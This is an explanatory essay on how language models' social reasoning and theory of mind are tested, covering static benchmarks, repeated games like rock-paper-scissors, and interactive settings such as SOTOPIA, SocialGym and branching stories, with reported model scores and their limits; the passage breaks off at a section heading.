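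Suppose a model speaks for Tracy after she bumps into Austin, and can open with a joke or an apology. The joke has a 70 percent chance of putting Austin at ease and leading to a conversation that scores 0.9. Otherwise it annoys him and the conversation scores 0.2, so the joke's expected score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The apology has a 95 percent chance of leading to a polite exchange that scores 0.8 and a 5 percent chance of leading to an awkward one that scores 0.5, so its expected score is about 0.79. The apology is the better opening, although the best conversation starts with the joke. With a friend who would enjoy the joke 95 percent of the time, the joke's expected score would rise to about 0.87, making it the better opening.

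These numbers are invented, and nobody could list every conversation that Tracy and Austin might have. Researchers instead run a limited number of conversations and average the scores, so luck affects the result. Static tests have an advantage here. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Play* that fixed questions about beliefs hold the evidence constant, so every model has the same information. In a live exchange, two models may soon face quite different situations because of what each has said.

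### What happens after the bump

Suppose Tracy says, "Sorry, it's packed in here." Austin could react in several ways.

| Austin's reaction | What Tracy might conclude | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| He laughs and says it's like this every morning | He doesn't mind | Chat, or leave it there |
| He looks at the floor and says nothing | He may be annoyed, shy or half asleep | Give him some space |
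| He winces and holds his shoulder | She hurt him | Ask whether he is all right |
| He says she could have waited for the next one | He thinks she was inconsiderate | Apologise properly |

SocialIQA's accepted answer, that Tracy wanted to squeeze into the elevator, is correct in all four rows, but it helps little in choosing what to say next, because that depends on Austin.

Some relevant facts are also private. Austin may have had a shoulder operation last month, and Tracy may be late for a job interview, but neither can know this about the other without being told. Someone answering a SocialIQA item has only the one or two sentences provided, while Tracy can ask Austin whether she hurt him. She also has to judge whether he would welcome the question, since a stranger may not want to discuss an operation in a crowded elevator.

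If Austin says nothing, Tracy may wrongly assume that he is angry, until he takes out an earphone and asks what she said. She then has to drop that assumption and speak to him as someone who hadn't heard her. Inferring anger from the silence is correct in the sense that most people would infer it too, but a model that kept apologising after that would still do badly.

People can also repair mistakes during a conversation. If Tracy jokes about personal space and then sees that Austin is in pain, she can apologise and offer to make room. He may end up thinking better of her than if she had said nothing. A static benchmark would mark the joke wrong and then present an unrelated item.

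Finally, Tracy's goals can conflict. She wants to be kind to Austin and get to her interview on time, and she may not want colleagues to overhear an argument. If the doors open on her floor just as he starts to complain, she can't fully meet all three goals. The original item has only one accepted motive, so a model doesn't have to give up one goal for another.

### How mistakes add up

Even a model that usually responds well may make a mistake somewhere in a long conversation. If it has a probability p of getting each turn right, and the turns are independent, its chance of n faultless turns in a row is

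p^n

If mistakes on different turns are independent, a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each turn has a 59 percent chance of getting through 5 turns without a mistake, a 35 percent chance for 10 and a 12 percent chance for 20. It would need to be right about 99.5 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of getting through 20 turns without a mistake.

This is only an illustration, because turns in a conversation aren't independent. If Tracy misreads Austin's silence, her next three remarks may all be wrong for the same reason. Mistakes would then cluster in some conversations and leave others with none. A model that is right on 90 percent of turns could get through anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of its 20-turn conversations without a mistake. The figure would be 90 percent if it got every turn wrong in the remaining conversations, and 0 if it made exactly two mistakes in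 every conversation.

The calculation also treats any mistake as a failure, although people often repair small ones. A conversation may still go well after two clumsy remarks if the speaker apologizes well, while a single cruel remark can ruin a conversation even if nothing else goes wrong. A model's ability to recover from mistakes may therefore matter more than how often it makes them.

Some evidence on how models recover from early mistakes comes from tasks that don't test social understanding. Laban et al. (2025) split instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. The models did considerably worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. They tended to make assumptions too early and stick to them. A model that can't give up an early guess about code may have similar trouble with an early guess about a person.

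### Between a single question and a live exchange

Many tests that use conversations are still static. Researchers give the model a finished conversation and ask questions about it, or have the model write a single next reply.

| Format | What the model receives | What its answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Single item | A short situation and a question | Nothing |
| Fixed transcript | A finished conversation, with questions or one reply to write | Nothing |
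| Live exchange | The partner's latest turn and the conversation so far | The partner's next turn and everything after it |

SocialIQA uses single items, while SOTOPIA uses live exchanges. A fixed transcript can test much that a single item can't, such as whether a model tracks who knows what over many turns.

FANToM (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that she has a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and has to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know. A model that answers "a golden retriever" has used information from the part of the conversation Kailey missed.

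Kim and colleagues ask about the same fact in several ways. The model has to describe Kailey's belief in its own words, choose it from two options, list everyone who knows the breed, and answer yes or no about whether each person knows it. The answers all depend on who was present, so a model that understands the situation should get them all right. If it gets some right and others wrong, its correct answers may depend on how the question is asked.

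Kim and colleagues found that thirteen models from the time did far worse than graduate students, even when the models reasoned step by step. After fine-tuning, one model did better than people on some types of question, but was still well behind them when it had to answer every type correctly. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the fine-tuning result still shows how a model can become good at a kind of question without a consistent grasp of who knows what.

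The model also receives the whole transcript, while a person in the conversation would know only what they had heard. A model in Kailey's place would have to detect that it had missed something and ask about the dog.

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) test whether models can follow a change of mind. They had language models write conversations in which someone's belief changes at a planned point. In one, a customer wants a restaurant table for the same evening and then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model being tested has to say what the customer believes now, what he believed before, and when he changed his mind.

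Six models, all older or fairly small, averaged 63.9 percent on questions about people's current beliefs but only 27.7 percent on questions about their earlier ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.3 percent on current beliefs and 40.9 percent on earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing on earlier beliefs, at 12.1 percent, probably because it often chose the new belief, which can be one of the wrong options. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to recent information crowding out what came before. They didn't give the questions to people, who may also find them hard.

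Clearing up a misunderstanding is easier for someone who remembers what the other person believed earlier. A restaurant manager who realises that the customer had expected a table that evening can apologise for the disappointment and suggest somewhere else. A manager who remembers only that the customer now knows the rule may just repeat it.

### Inferring a state of mind and using it

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model can recognise a speaker's state of mind and whether it can work out what follows from it. It uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of a speaker's beliefs, wishes, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. In the other, it gets only a description of the speaker's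 state of mind and chooses from four options how the conversation continued.

GPT-5 got 93 to 95 percent of the descriptions right, depending on the type of conversation, but only 15 to 17 percent of the continuations. Most of the 14 models showed a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, getting 80 to 87 percent of the continuations right. In a sample of 20 continuations, a professional counsellor got all of them right. Another expert, who was one of the paper's authors, got 80 percent of the sample right, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

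These results don't establish that most models understand people's states of mind but can't use them. Many models did much worse than the 25 percent they would have got by guessing, so something must have drawn them to the wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote those answers to resemble the real continuation, and may have made them fit the description more neatly than what the person actually said, since people often don't say exactly what one would expect. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to between 62 and 95 percent. They see this as evidence that the harder version removes shortcuts. It may also be evidence that models can do better on the harder version by recognising GPT-4o's writing, and they acknowledge that traces of its style may remain.

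Crowdworkers scored only 24 to 32 percent on choosing descriptions, about what they would get by guessing, while most models scored above 80 percent. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the workers lost concentration over the long texts. If so, the gap doesn't show that models understand these conversations better than ordinary people do.

SimpleToM, as Yadav and colleagues describe it, found a related gap using short synthetic stories. Leading models could usually identify what a character knew but were worse at applying it to the character's behaviour. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton has gone off, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf.

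### Norms in a written dialogue

ProsocialDialog (2022) brings Social Chemistry's rules-of-thumb into written dialogues. One speaker says something objectionable, and the other responds with a suitable rule in mind. A model that continues such a dialogue has to raise the matter in a way the other person might listen to, not just label the conduct as rude or wrong. But the other speaker's next line is already written, so the dialogue can't show whether the model's own wording would have persuaded or offended them.

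In a conversation, the user can also challenge the model's verdict. Suppose a user describes refusing a lunch made by a coworker's wife, and the model says this was rude. If the user then explains that the dish contained nuts and they have an allergy, the model should change its verdict. If the user only repeats, more angrily, that it wasn't rude, the model has no new reason to change it. A test that scored every change of verdict the same way would either penalise the sensible response to the allergy or reward giving in to the anger, so researchers would have to look at what the user said before deciding whether the model had done well.

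### Literal and functional theory of mind

The tests so far mostly measure whether a model can tell what someone else thinks or will do. In conversation, the model also has to choose what to do itself. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behaviour. They argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks test only the literal kind and are therefore "broken" for language models. By these definitions, choosing how a conversation continues in DialToM is a literal task because the model predicts what other people say rather than deciding what to say itself, though Yadav and colleagues call it functional.

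Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can usually assume people will act on their predictions about others. Someone who knows that a friend is about to turn left will normally use that knowledge when deciding where to walk. But a language model can predict correctly in answer to one question and fail to use that prediction in answer to the next.

They demonstrated this with rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against a partner who made the same move every time: always rock, always paper or always scissors. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Separately from choosing its move, the model had to predict the partner's. Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind by the share of correct predictions, and functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much the model earned below the best possible play:

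regret per round = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (best possible reward − actual reward)

T is the number of rounds. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point per round. Random play wins, ties and loses equally often, so it earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1.

Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8 percent of the time, but its regret was 0.971, about as bad as choosing at random. If it had always played the best reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been only 0.048. Its predictions were wrong 3.2 percent of the time, and replying to a wrong prediction either ties or loses, which scores 1.5 points less on average than the best reply to the actual move (0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048).

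Riemer and colleagues also tested a simple learning program that tracked past moves and rewards, and a later model trained to reason before answering. The partner in the last row plays in a tit-for-tat style, so its moves depend on the model's own moves.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
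| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 32B, tit-for-tat partner | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 |

The distilled DeepSeek model had the opposite problem from Llama-2. It played slightly better than the simple program against partners who never changed their move, even though its stated predictions were often wrong. It predicted and played poorly against the tit-for-tat partner. So the accuracy of a model's predictions isn't a reliable guide to how well it plays.

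Giving the models more help had mixed results. When Mixtral had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, its regret was still 0.643, although acting on those predictions would have given 0.119. Riemer and colleagues also told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 with added instructions to maximise its reward. The simple program did better without being told the move. Llama-3's regret was lowest, at 0.103, when the researchers told it the move but left the payoffs out of its instructions. When it didn't know the move, its lowest regret was 0.121, after it had seen three examples of good reasoning.

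One objection is that random play is sensible in rock-paper-scissors because it is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues reply that a player should adapt to its actual partner. If the partner has played rock for 50 rounds, a player who still chooses at random to guard against a brilliant opponent gives up easy wins. An assistant that treated every user as the most difficult one imaginable would have a similar problem.

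### What newer models do

More recent models are much better at this kind of game. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these programs more often than people did and found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller openly available model, did worse as the games went on. Every player had more trouble with programs that adapted to them.

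Wang and colleagues counted wins and didn't ask the models for predictions, so they can't say whether those predictions would have matched the models' play. But their results make it hard to argue that leading models still can't respond to a simple partner.

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in a harder game with two possible moves. The seeker wins by choosing the same move as the opponent, and the hider wins by choosing a different one. The opponents were programs that formed beliefs about what the model would do, and the researchers could check those beliefs exactly. When GPT-5.4 was told what the opponent believed, it made the best choice 96.3 percent of the time, up from 66.7 percent. When it had to work out the belief from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess.

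The main difficulty therefore seems to have shifted from using information about a partner to inferring it. Llama-3 often failed to make the right move even when it knew what its partner would do, while GPT-5.4 could use such information well but had trouble inferring it. Both findings about GPT-5.4 need repeating, because the first comes from only six matches, with 54 decisions per condition, and the second from a separate set of 24 matches. Having GPT-5.4 write down a prediction before it moved improved its results as a hider by about 9 points per 50-round match, but made no clear difference when it was the seeker.

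Smaller models still fail to act on the information they encode about an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-move games. They trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity. Playing the best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 captured only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

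The estimate may be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves, since a similar probe given only the moves did nearly as well. Even so, the models had the information they needed and used it poorly. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models got worse at updating their estimates as the games went on. In the two-move games, the match between their internal updates and what probability theory requires fell by more than half within ten rounds. A test that stopped after two or three rounds would not have shown this decline.

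Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, consider three explanations for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless prompted, or represent the other person's beliefs without using them to choose an action. They suggest that models may apply what they know about minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind test. That would be a serious problem for static benchmarks, because the questions would prompt the skill they are meant to measure. In conversation, a user who is upset about a cancelled holiday doesn't usually ask the model to identify their beliefs and feelings.

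The game results don't show which explanation is right. GPT-5.4's trouble inferring beliefs fits the first, and the gains some models make when they write down a prediction before choosing fit the second. The smaller models' results fit the third. Sobotka and colleagues tested the third explanation more directly by altering the models' internal estimates of the opponent. In the two-move games, this shifted the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so the estimates influence the choices only weakly.

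### How much a matrix game can show

Rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek are matrix games, in which a table gives the payoff for every combination of moves. They represent only a narrow part of social life, because the players can't talk, ask questions or apologise, each has only two or three moves, and everyone knows what counts as winning. In the elevator, Tracy could say countless things, and it isn't clear what a good outcome would be.

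Riemer and colleagues chose such simple games because they make it possible to calculate the best reply and separate prediction from action. One clear counterexample is enough for their main argument, and a simple game can provide it. If a model can predict a move almost perfectly and still not respond to it, researchers can't assume that prediction leads to good conduct in more complicated settings.

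The games are much less useful as evidence that a model is socially capable. The Gemini models' wins show that they can detect and exploit a pattern. Someone who noticed that a friend always gives in after the second request, and used this to get their way, would score well by the same standard. Riemer and colleagues recommend richer games such as Codenames and Taboo, in which partners have to help each other understand a word. These games at least use language and reward cooperation, although a poor clue in Taboo rarely hurts anyone.

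## How do interactive tests work, and how do models do in them?

Interactive tests score players' interactions in two main ways. In SOTOPIA, two players hold an open conversation and a judge scores it afterwards. In SocialGym, the players compete in games whose rules decide the winner.

### A chair sale in SOTOPIA

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has pairs of players, who can be language models or people, take on characters and pursue private goals in conversation. In one scenario, one character is selling an antique chair, asking $100, and the other is interested in it. Both players know this, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so no price meets both goals.

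Each player also gets a character. GPT-4 wrote 40 characters, each with an age, an occupation, a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. How much players can see about each other's characters depends on the characters' relationship.

| Relationship | What a player can see of the other character |
|---|---|
| Family members, friends or romantic partners | Everything except secrets |
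| Acquaintances | Name, occupation, pronouns and some public information |
| Strangers | Nothing |

Knowing about the other person is useful because the best approach depends on who they are. One SOTOPIA task is to get a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a partner who values conformity might respond to an argument about good manners, while a caring one might respond better to hearing that the texting hurts. A player dealing with a stranger has to find out what the other person is like during the conversation.

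The players take turns, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The buyer of the chair might offer $70, shake their head at the reply, take out four $20 notes, wait in silence and then walk away. An episode, which is one complete run of the test, ends when a player leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose that limit because people could usually finish the tasks within it.

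Some of SOTOPIA's scenarios were based on the static datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 situations from SocialIQA, 20 from Social Chemistry and 20 from two other datasets as inspiration, and asked it to find a point on which two people might disagree at first and would have to work out together. For example, Alex's spilled dinner could become a SOTOPIA task if Alex wanted help with the floor and a roommate wanted to leave for the cinema. Another 30 scenarios, including haggling over second-hand goods, came from templates. Each of the 90 scenarios had five pairs of characters, which made 450 tasks.

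### Seven scores for one conversation

After each episode, a judge who knows both players' private goals reads the conversation and gives each player seven scores. The judge can be a person or a language model.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge would ask about the chair's buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How close did the buyer come to paying $80? |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer act naturally and in character? |
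| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer learn something new and important, such as that a leg had been repaired? |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Do the two get on better or worse than before? |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did the buyer gain or lose money or goods? |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer give away something private? |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer break a norm or a law? |

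Players can only lose points for secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping both as the least one should expect. The overall score is the plain average of all seven:

overall = (goal + believability + knowledge + relationship + financial + secret + rules) ÷ 7

The highest possible overall score is therefore (10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 7, or about 5.7, so a score of 3 is better than it would be if the maximum were 10.

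Using several scores helps separate success from good conduct. Suppose the buyer gets the chair for $80 by falsely claiming that a nearby shop sells the same one for $60. The buyer would get full marks for the goal but should lose points for social rules, and for the relationship too if the seller finds out.

### The first results

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues had four models play one another, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are each model's average scores across all its partners.

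| Model | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 1.94 | 3.73 | −0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 1.23 | 3.40 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.38 | 0.91 | 3.11 | −0.14 |
| MPT-30B | 4.10 | 0.58 | 2.11 | −0.07 |

Human raters scored all of these models except MPT-30B and put them in the same order on goals. The two weakest models often slipped out of character, failed to move the conversation forward or didn't respond to what the other player had said. In one episode, the players had to find out whether they had a mutual friend. Llama-2 repeatedly didn't answer GPT-4's question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed the task.

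GPT-4 was no better than the weaker models at keeping secrets. In one scenario, two prisoners talk shortly before an execution, and one has to persuade the other to confess. The model playing the persuader opened by revealing the character's secret, that she had covered up something her brother did. This may have been a reasonable tactic, since people sometimes confide in others to encourage them to open up. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a secret can build trust, but the secret score counts it only as a loss.

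They then compared GPT-4 with people on the 20 tasks they estimated were hardest for it. People played 40 episodes with GPT-4 and 20 with one another, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model.

| Player | Partner | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person | Person | 6.15 | 6.05 |

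People did better than GPT-4, though with human raters the gap was statistically significant only for people who had played against GPT-4. The choice of tasks favoured people, because Zhou and colleagues picked 20 tasks on which GPT-4 was likely to do badly, with no matching set that people find hard. The result shows that GPT-4 had weaknesses people didn't share, but not how the two would compare on all 450 tasks.

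One of those weaknesses was in bargaining. In a phone sale with an asking price of $650, the buyer's target was $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so further haggling could only push the price above its target. A person given the same role offered $400 and argued that a private seller provides no warranty and that someone might have tampered with the phone's parts. Starting below the price one hopes to pay is common advice, so GPT-4 had probably learned it, but it didn't reliably apply it as the buyer.

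GPT-4 was also long-winded, averaging 45.5 words a turn compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept restating the other player's point before answering. People rarely do this when buying a phone, though therapists and mediators do it to show that they are listening.

When two players had to agree on what music to listen to, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. Holding out can earn a higher goal score, but this difference is harder to call a weakness in GPT-4, because many people would rather be with someone who takes turns. When people and GPT-4 played each other, people also lost slightly more points for breaking social rules, 0.60 compared with none for GPT-4.

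### Later scores on SOTOPIA

Scores have risen since then. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), newer models played both sides of each conversation. GPT-4o averaged 8.19 for goals on the full set of tasks and 6.97 on the hard ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.29 on the full set. Small models have also caught up with the original GPT-4. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.73 for Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, although it used a different partner and judge.

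Wang and colleagues also trained small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, specifically for these conversations. Before each reply, the model selected how much reasoning to do, from none to comparing several strategies and predicting how each would turn out. Training rewarded replies that a language model judged to bring the character closer to its goal, and penalized long answers. The trained models beat GPT-4o by up to 15.6 percent. Training aimed at goal scores can therefore raise them substantially, but the gains may not carry over to other kinds of conversation.

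A goal score of 8.2 leaves less than 1.8 points for improvement, because even perfect players would average less than 10 on tasks with conflicting goals. For example, if one model plays both the buyer and the seller of the chair, it can't fully meet both goals, because one target price is $80 and the other is $90. These scores are also a poor guide to how much today's best models can still improve, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

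### SocialGym and its 22 games

SOTOPIA needs a judge because an open conversation has no rules that determine who did well. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using games, whose rules decide every outcome. It extends SOTOPIA's software to handle more than two players and includes 22 games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves.

The Chameleon shows how such a game can test social skill. Four of the five players, the Citizens, know a secret word, and the fifth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Every player gives a clue about the word, then they all discuss who the Chameleon might be and vote. A Chameleon who is caught can still try to guess the word. A Citizen therefore needs a clue that other Citizens will recognise but won't help the Chameleon. This requires keeping track of who knows what, as in FANToM's conversation about the dog, but here the model also has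 to act on that knowledge.

He and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven openly available models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. All are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The models played 4,588 episodes, always against a different model. In team games, one model filled every seat on a team. In games with hidden roles, each model played both sides, such as Werewolf and Villager.

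### How Elo ratings work

He and colleagues combined the results into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. A player's rating depends on whom they beat as well as how often they win. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 percent chance, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent. Chess organisations update ratings after each game, but He and colleagues found the ratings that best fit all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. They set the average rating to 1000 and counted a tie as half a win.

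Elo ratings are relative, so a model rated 1100 did well against the other nine, but its rating might fall if stronger models joined the tournament. No people took part, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the best models would beat casual human players at Werewolves.

The ratings cover the 18 competitive games. For the other four, which are about cooperation and coordination, He and colleagues report how often a model earned more than another player in the same episode. This is an awkward measure of cooperation. In the Public Goods Game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. A player who always pays in everything can never earn more than the others, so they would score 0 percent even if their generosity made the whole group richer. Gemma3-4B scored 0 percent, and we can't tell from this score alone whether it was generous or played badly.

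### No model was best at everything

GPT-5-mini had the highest overall rating, followed by GPT-4o, and the smallest models had the lowest. The ratings for each family of games follow this order less closely. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Family | Example | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Rock-paper-scissors | 1123 | 1020 | 1055 | 975 |
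| Economic games | Bargaining over a pile of tokens | 1163 | 983 | 1000 | 1016 |
| Bluffing games | Sheriff of Nottingham, about smuggling | 1082 | 1055 | 1019 | 1003 |
| Hidden roles | Werewolves | 1139 | 1115 | 903 | 857 |
| Social strategy | Survivor, about alliances | 1110 | 1013 | 963 | 944 |

In the games with hidden roles, GPT-5-mini's lead of 282 points over Qwen3-1.7B gives it an expected win rate of about 84 percent. These games involve a lot of conversation, and the stronger models clearly did better in them. In the economic games, the nine models below GPT-5-mini had such close scores that their order may be due to chance.

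Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest rated overall, ranked first in the Minority Game, Insider and Sheriff of Nottingham. In the Minority Game, players try to choose the less popular of two options. In Insider, they ask questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants bring bags of goods past a Sheriff, who can inspect the bags or take a bribe to let them through.

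The Sheriff results suggest how a weak model can win. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20 percent of the bags that came with a bribe and GPT-4o only 29 percent, while Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84 percent. Taking the bribe earned the Sheriff slightly more gold than an inspection, but the smuggler gained even more, and the player with the most gold wins. Qwen3-1.7B's inspections may not have come from strategic reasoning, since a habit of distrusting people who offer bribes would have been enough. Its first-place rankings are less certain than its overall rating, because each model played only 54 episodes of most games.

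GPT-5-mini made a similar choice in Bargaining, where it accepted 81 percent of offers that gave it less than half the tokens. GPT-4o turned down 78 percent of such offers. The aim of the game is to finish ahead of the other player, so accepting them is a mistake. In ordinary life, taking the smaller share is often sensible when the alternative is nothing, so it's debatable whether GPT-5-mini's choices show poor social judgment.

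### Secrets, suspicion and advice

Some models were much better on one side of a game than on the other, a difference that a single score for the game would not show. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions, and hidden Spies try to make the missions fail. GPT-5-mini had the best rating of all the models when playing against the Spies (1296) but an average one as a Spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was about as good a Spy (1050) but had the worst rating against the Spies (603). It could hide among the other players as a Spy but was poor at working out who the Spies were when it played against them.

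Even the better models leaked secrets. In the Chameleon, five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word as their clue, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. In one game, the word was "sleet" and all four of its Citizens gave the clue "sleet". GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did this, but GPT-5-mini named the word in the later discussion in 70 percent of its games, and GPT-4o in 96 percent. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the sensible clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that these all pointed to rugby. A caught Chameleon guessed the word 63 percent of the time when someone had named it, and 15 percent of the time otherwise.

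The models kept the word secret while giving clues, when secrecy was the obvious task, but not when they had to explain their suspicions. This failure would be hard to find with a single question about who knows the word. The instructions may have contributed, because they included no warning to the Citizens that the Chameleon could read their messages. They did list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, so a careful reader could have worked it out.

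The models also differed in how well they spotted opponents. When GPT-5-mini played the Villagers in Werewolves, 77 percent of its daytime votes were for a Werewolf, compared with 16 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Random voting would give 43 percent.

He and colleagues then tested whether written advice helps. GPT-5-mini played ten games against itself, read the records and wrote itself a strategy guide. In Werewolves, the guide raised the Werewolves' win rate from 37 to 67 percent, but similar guides made little difference in Spyfall and Resistance. GPT-5-mini also wrote a guide to Resistance from the rules alone, which advised Spies to sabotage every mission that both of them were on. This exposed them both, and they won just 1 of 60 games.

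SocialGym covers only part of what people do in conversation. Players can talk freely in only 11 of its 22 games, and every game has a clear winner or a numerical score. Comforting a friend or apologising to a neighbour has neither, so SOTOPIA's open conversations suit these situations better.

### Stories with branches

*SOCIALEVAL* is a cross between a multiple-choice test and a live conversation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write its 153 branching stories. In one, the main character is being bullied and wants it to stop. The model plays this character and, at each turning point, picks from about two written replies, such as confronting the bully or asking a teacher for help. Each choice leads to a different scene. The average story has between nine and ten possible plot lines, and only one or two of its endings achieve the character's goal.

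The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached the goal in 47.1 percent of the stories in Chinese and 45.7 percent in English. People averaged 61.8 and 55.2 percent, though these figures come from only 20 graduate students who played 14 stories each.

The gap between people and models was widest in stories where the character tries to get something at other people's expense. In Chinese stories about luring someone into acting against their own interests, people succeeded 65 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 27 percent. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to give friendly, positive replies even when these led to failure, while people adapted to the character they were playing. This lowers the models' scores, but many users would be glad that an assistant tends not to manipulate people. The tendency toward friendly replies also hurt the models' results in stories about ordinary competition.

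A branching story gives every model the same choices, which makes results easy to compare, but a model can't say anything the screenwriters didn't think of. When Chen and colleagues let five models write their own replies, about two-thirds of the Chinese replies and 60 percent of the English ones resembled one of the scripted options, and the test has no way to continue the story from the rest.

### Forty conversations with the same person

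A SOTOPIA episode lasts at most 20 turns, and afterward the characters keep no memory of each other. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) instead puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row, so earlier conversations can affect later ones. For example, one character may have to ask the other for a donation to charity several times, and someone who has already given may be less willing to give again.

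Goel and Zhu tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 with two kinds of memory. When the models received complete records of all earlier episodes, their scores for goals and believability fell steadily. The models mixed up the two characters and pursued goals from earlier conversations. When they received a short summary of each episode instead, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed close to perfect. The complete records contained everything in the summaries and more, so a lack of information did not cause the decline.

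Most of the 40 scenarios could be handled without remembering anything, so Goel and Zhu wrote five more that depended on earlier episodes. The models' goal scores dropped sharply on these, even with summaries, while people's scores stayed high. A summary can leave out a detail that matters later, which may explain part of the drop.

The fall in believability looks steeper than it otherwise might because of how Goel and Zhu calculated it. They took 5 points off a 10-point score for each checklist item a model failed, so failing two items reduced even a perfect score to zero. A model could fail an item by repeating a sentence, for example, or by not leaving once both goals were settled.

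### A partner who is hard to understand

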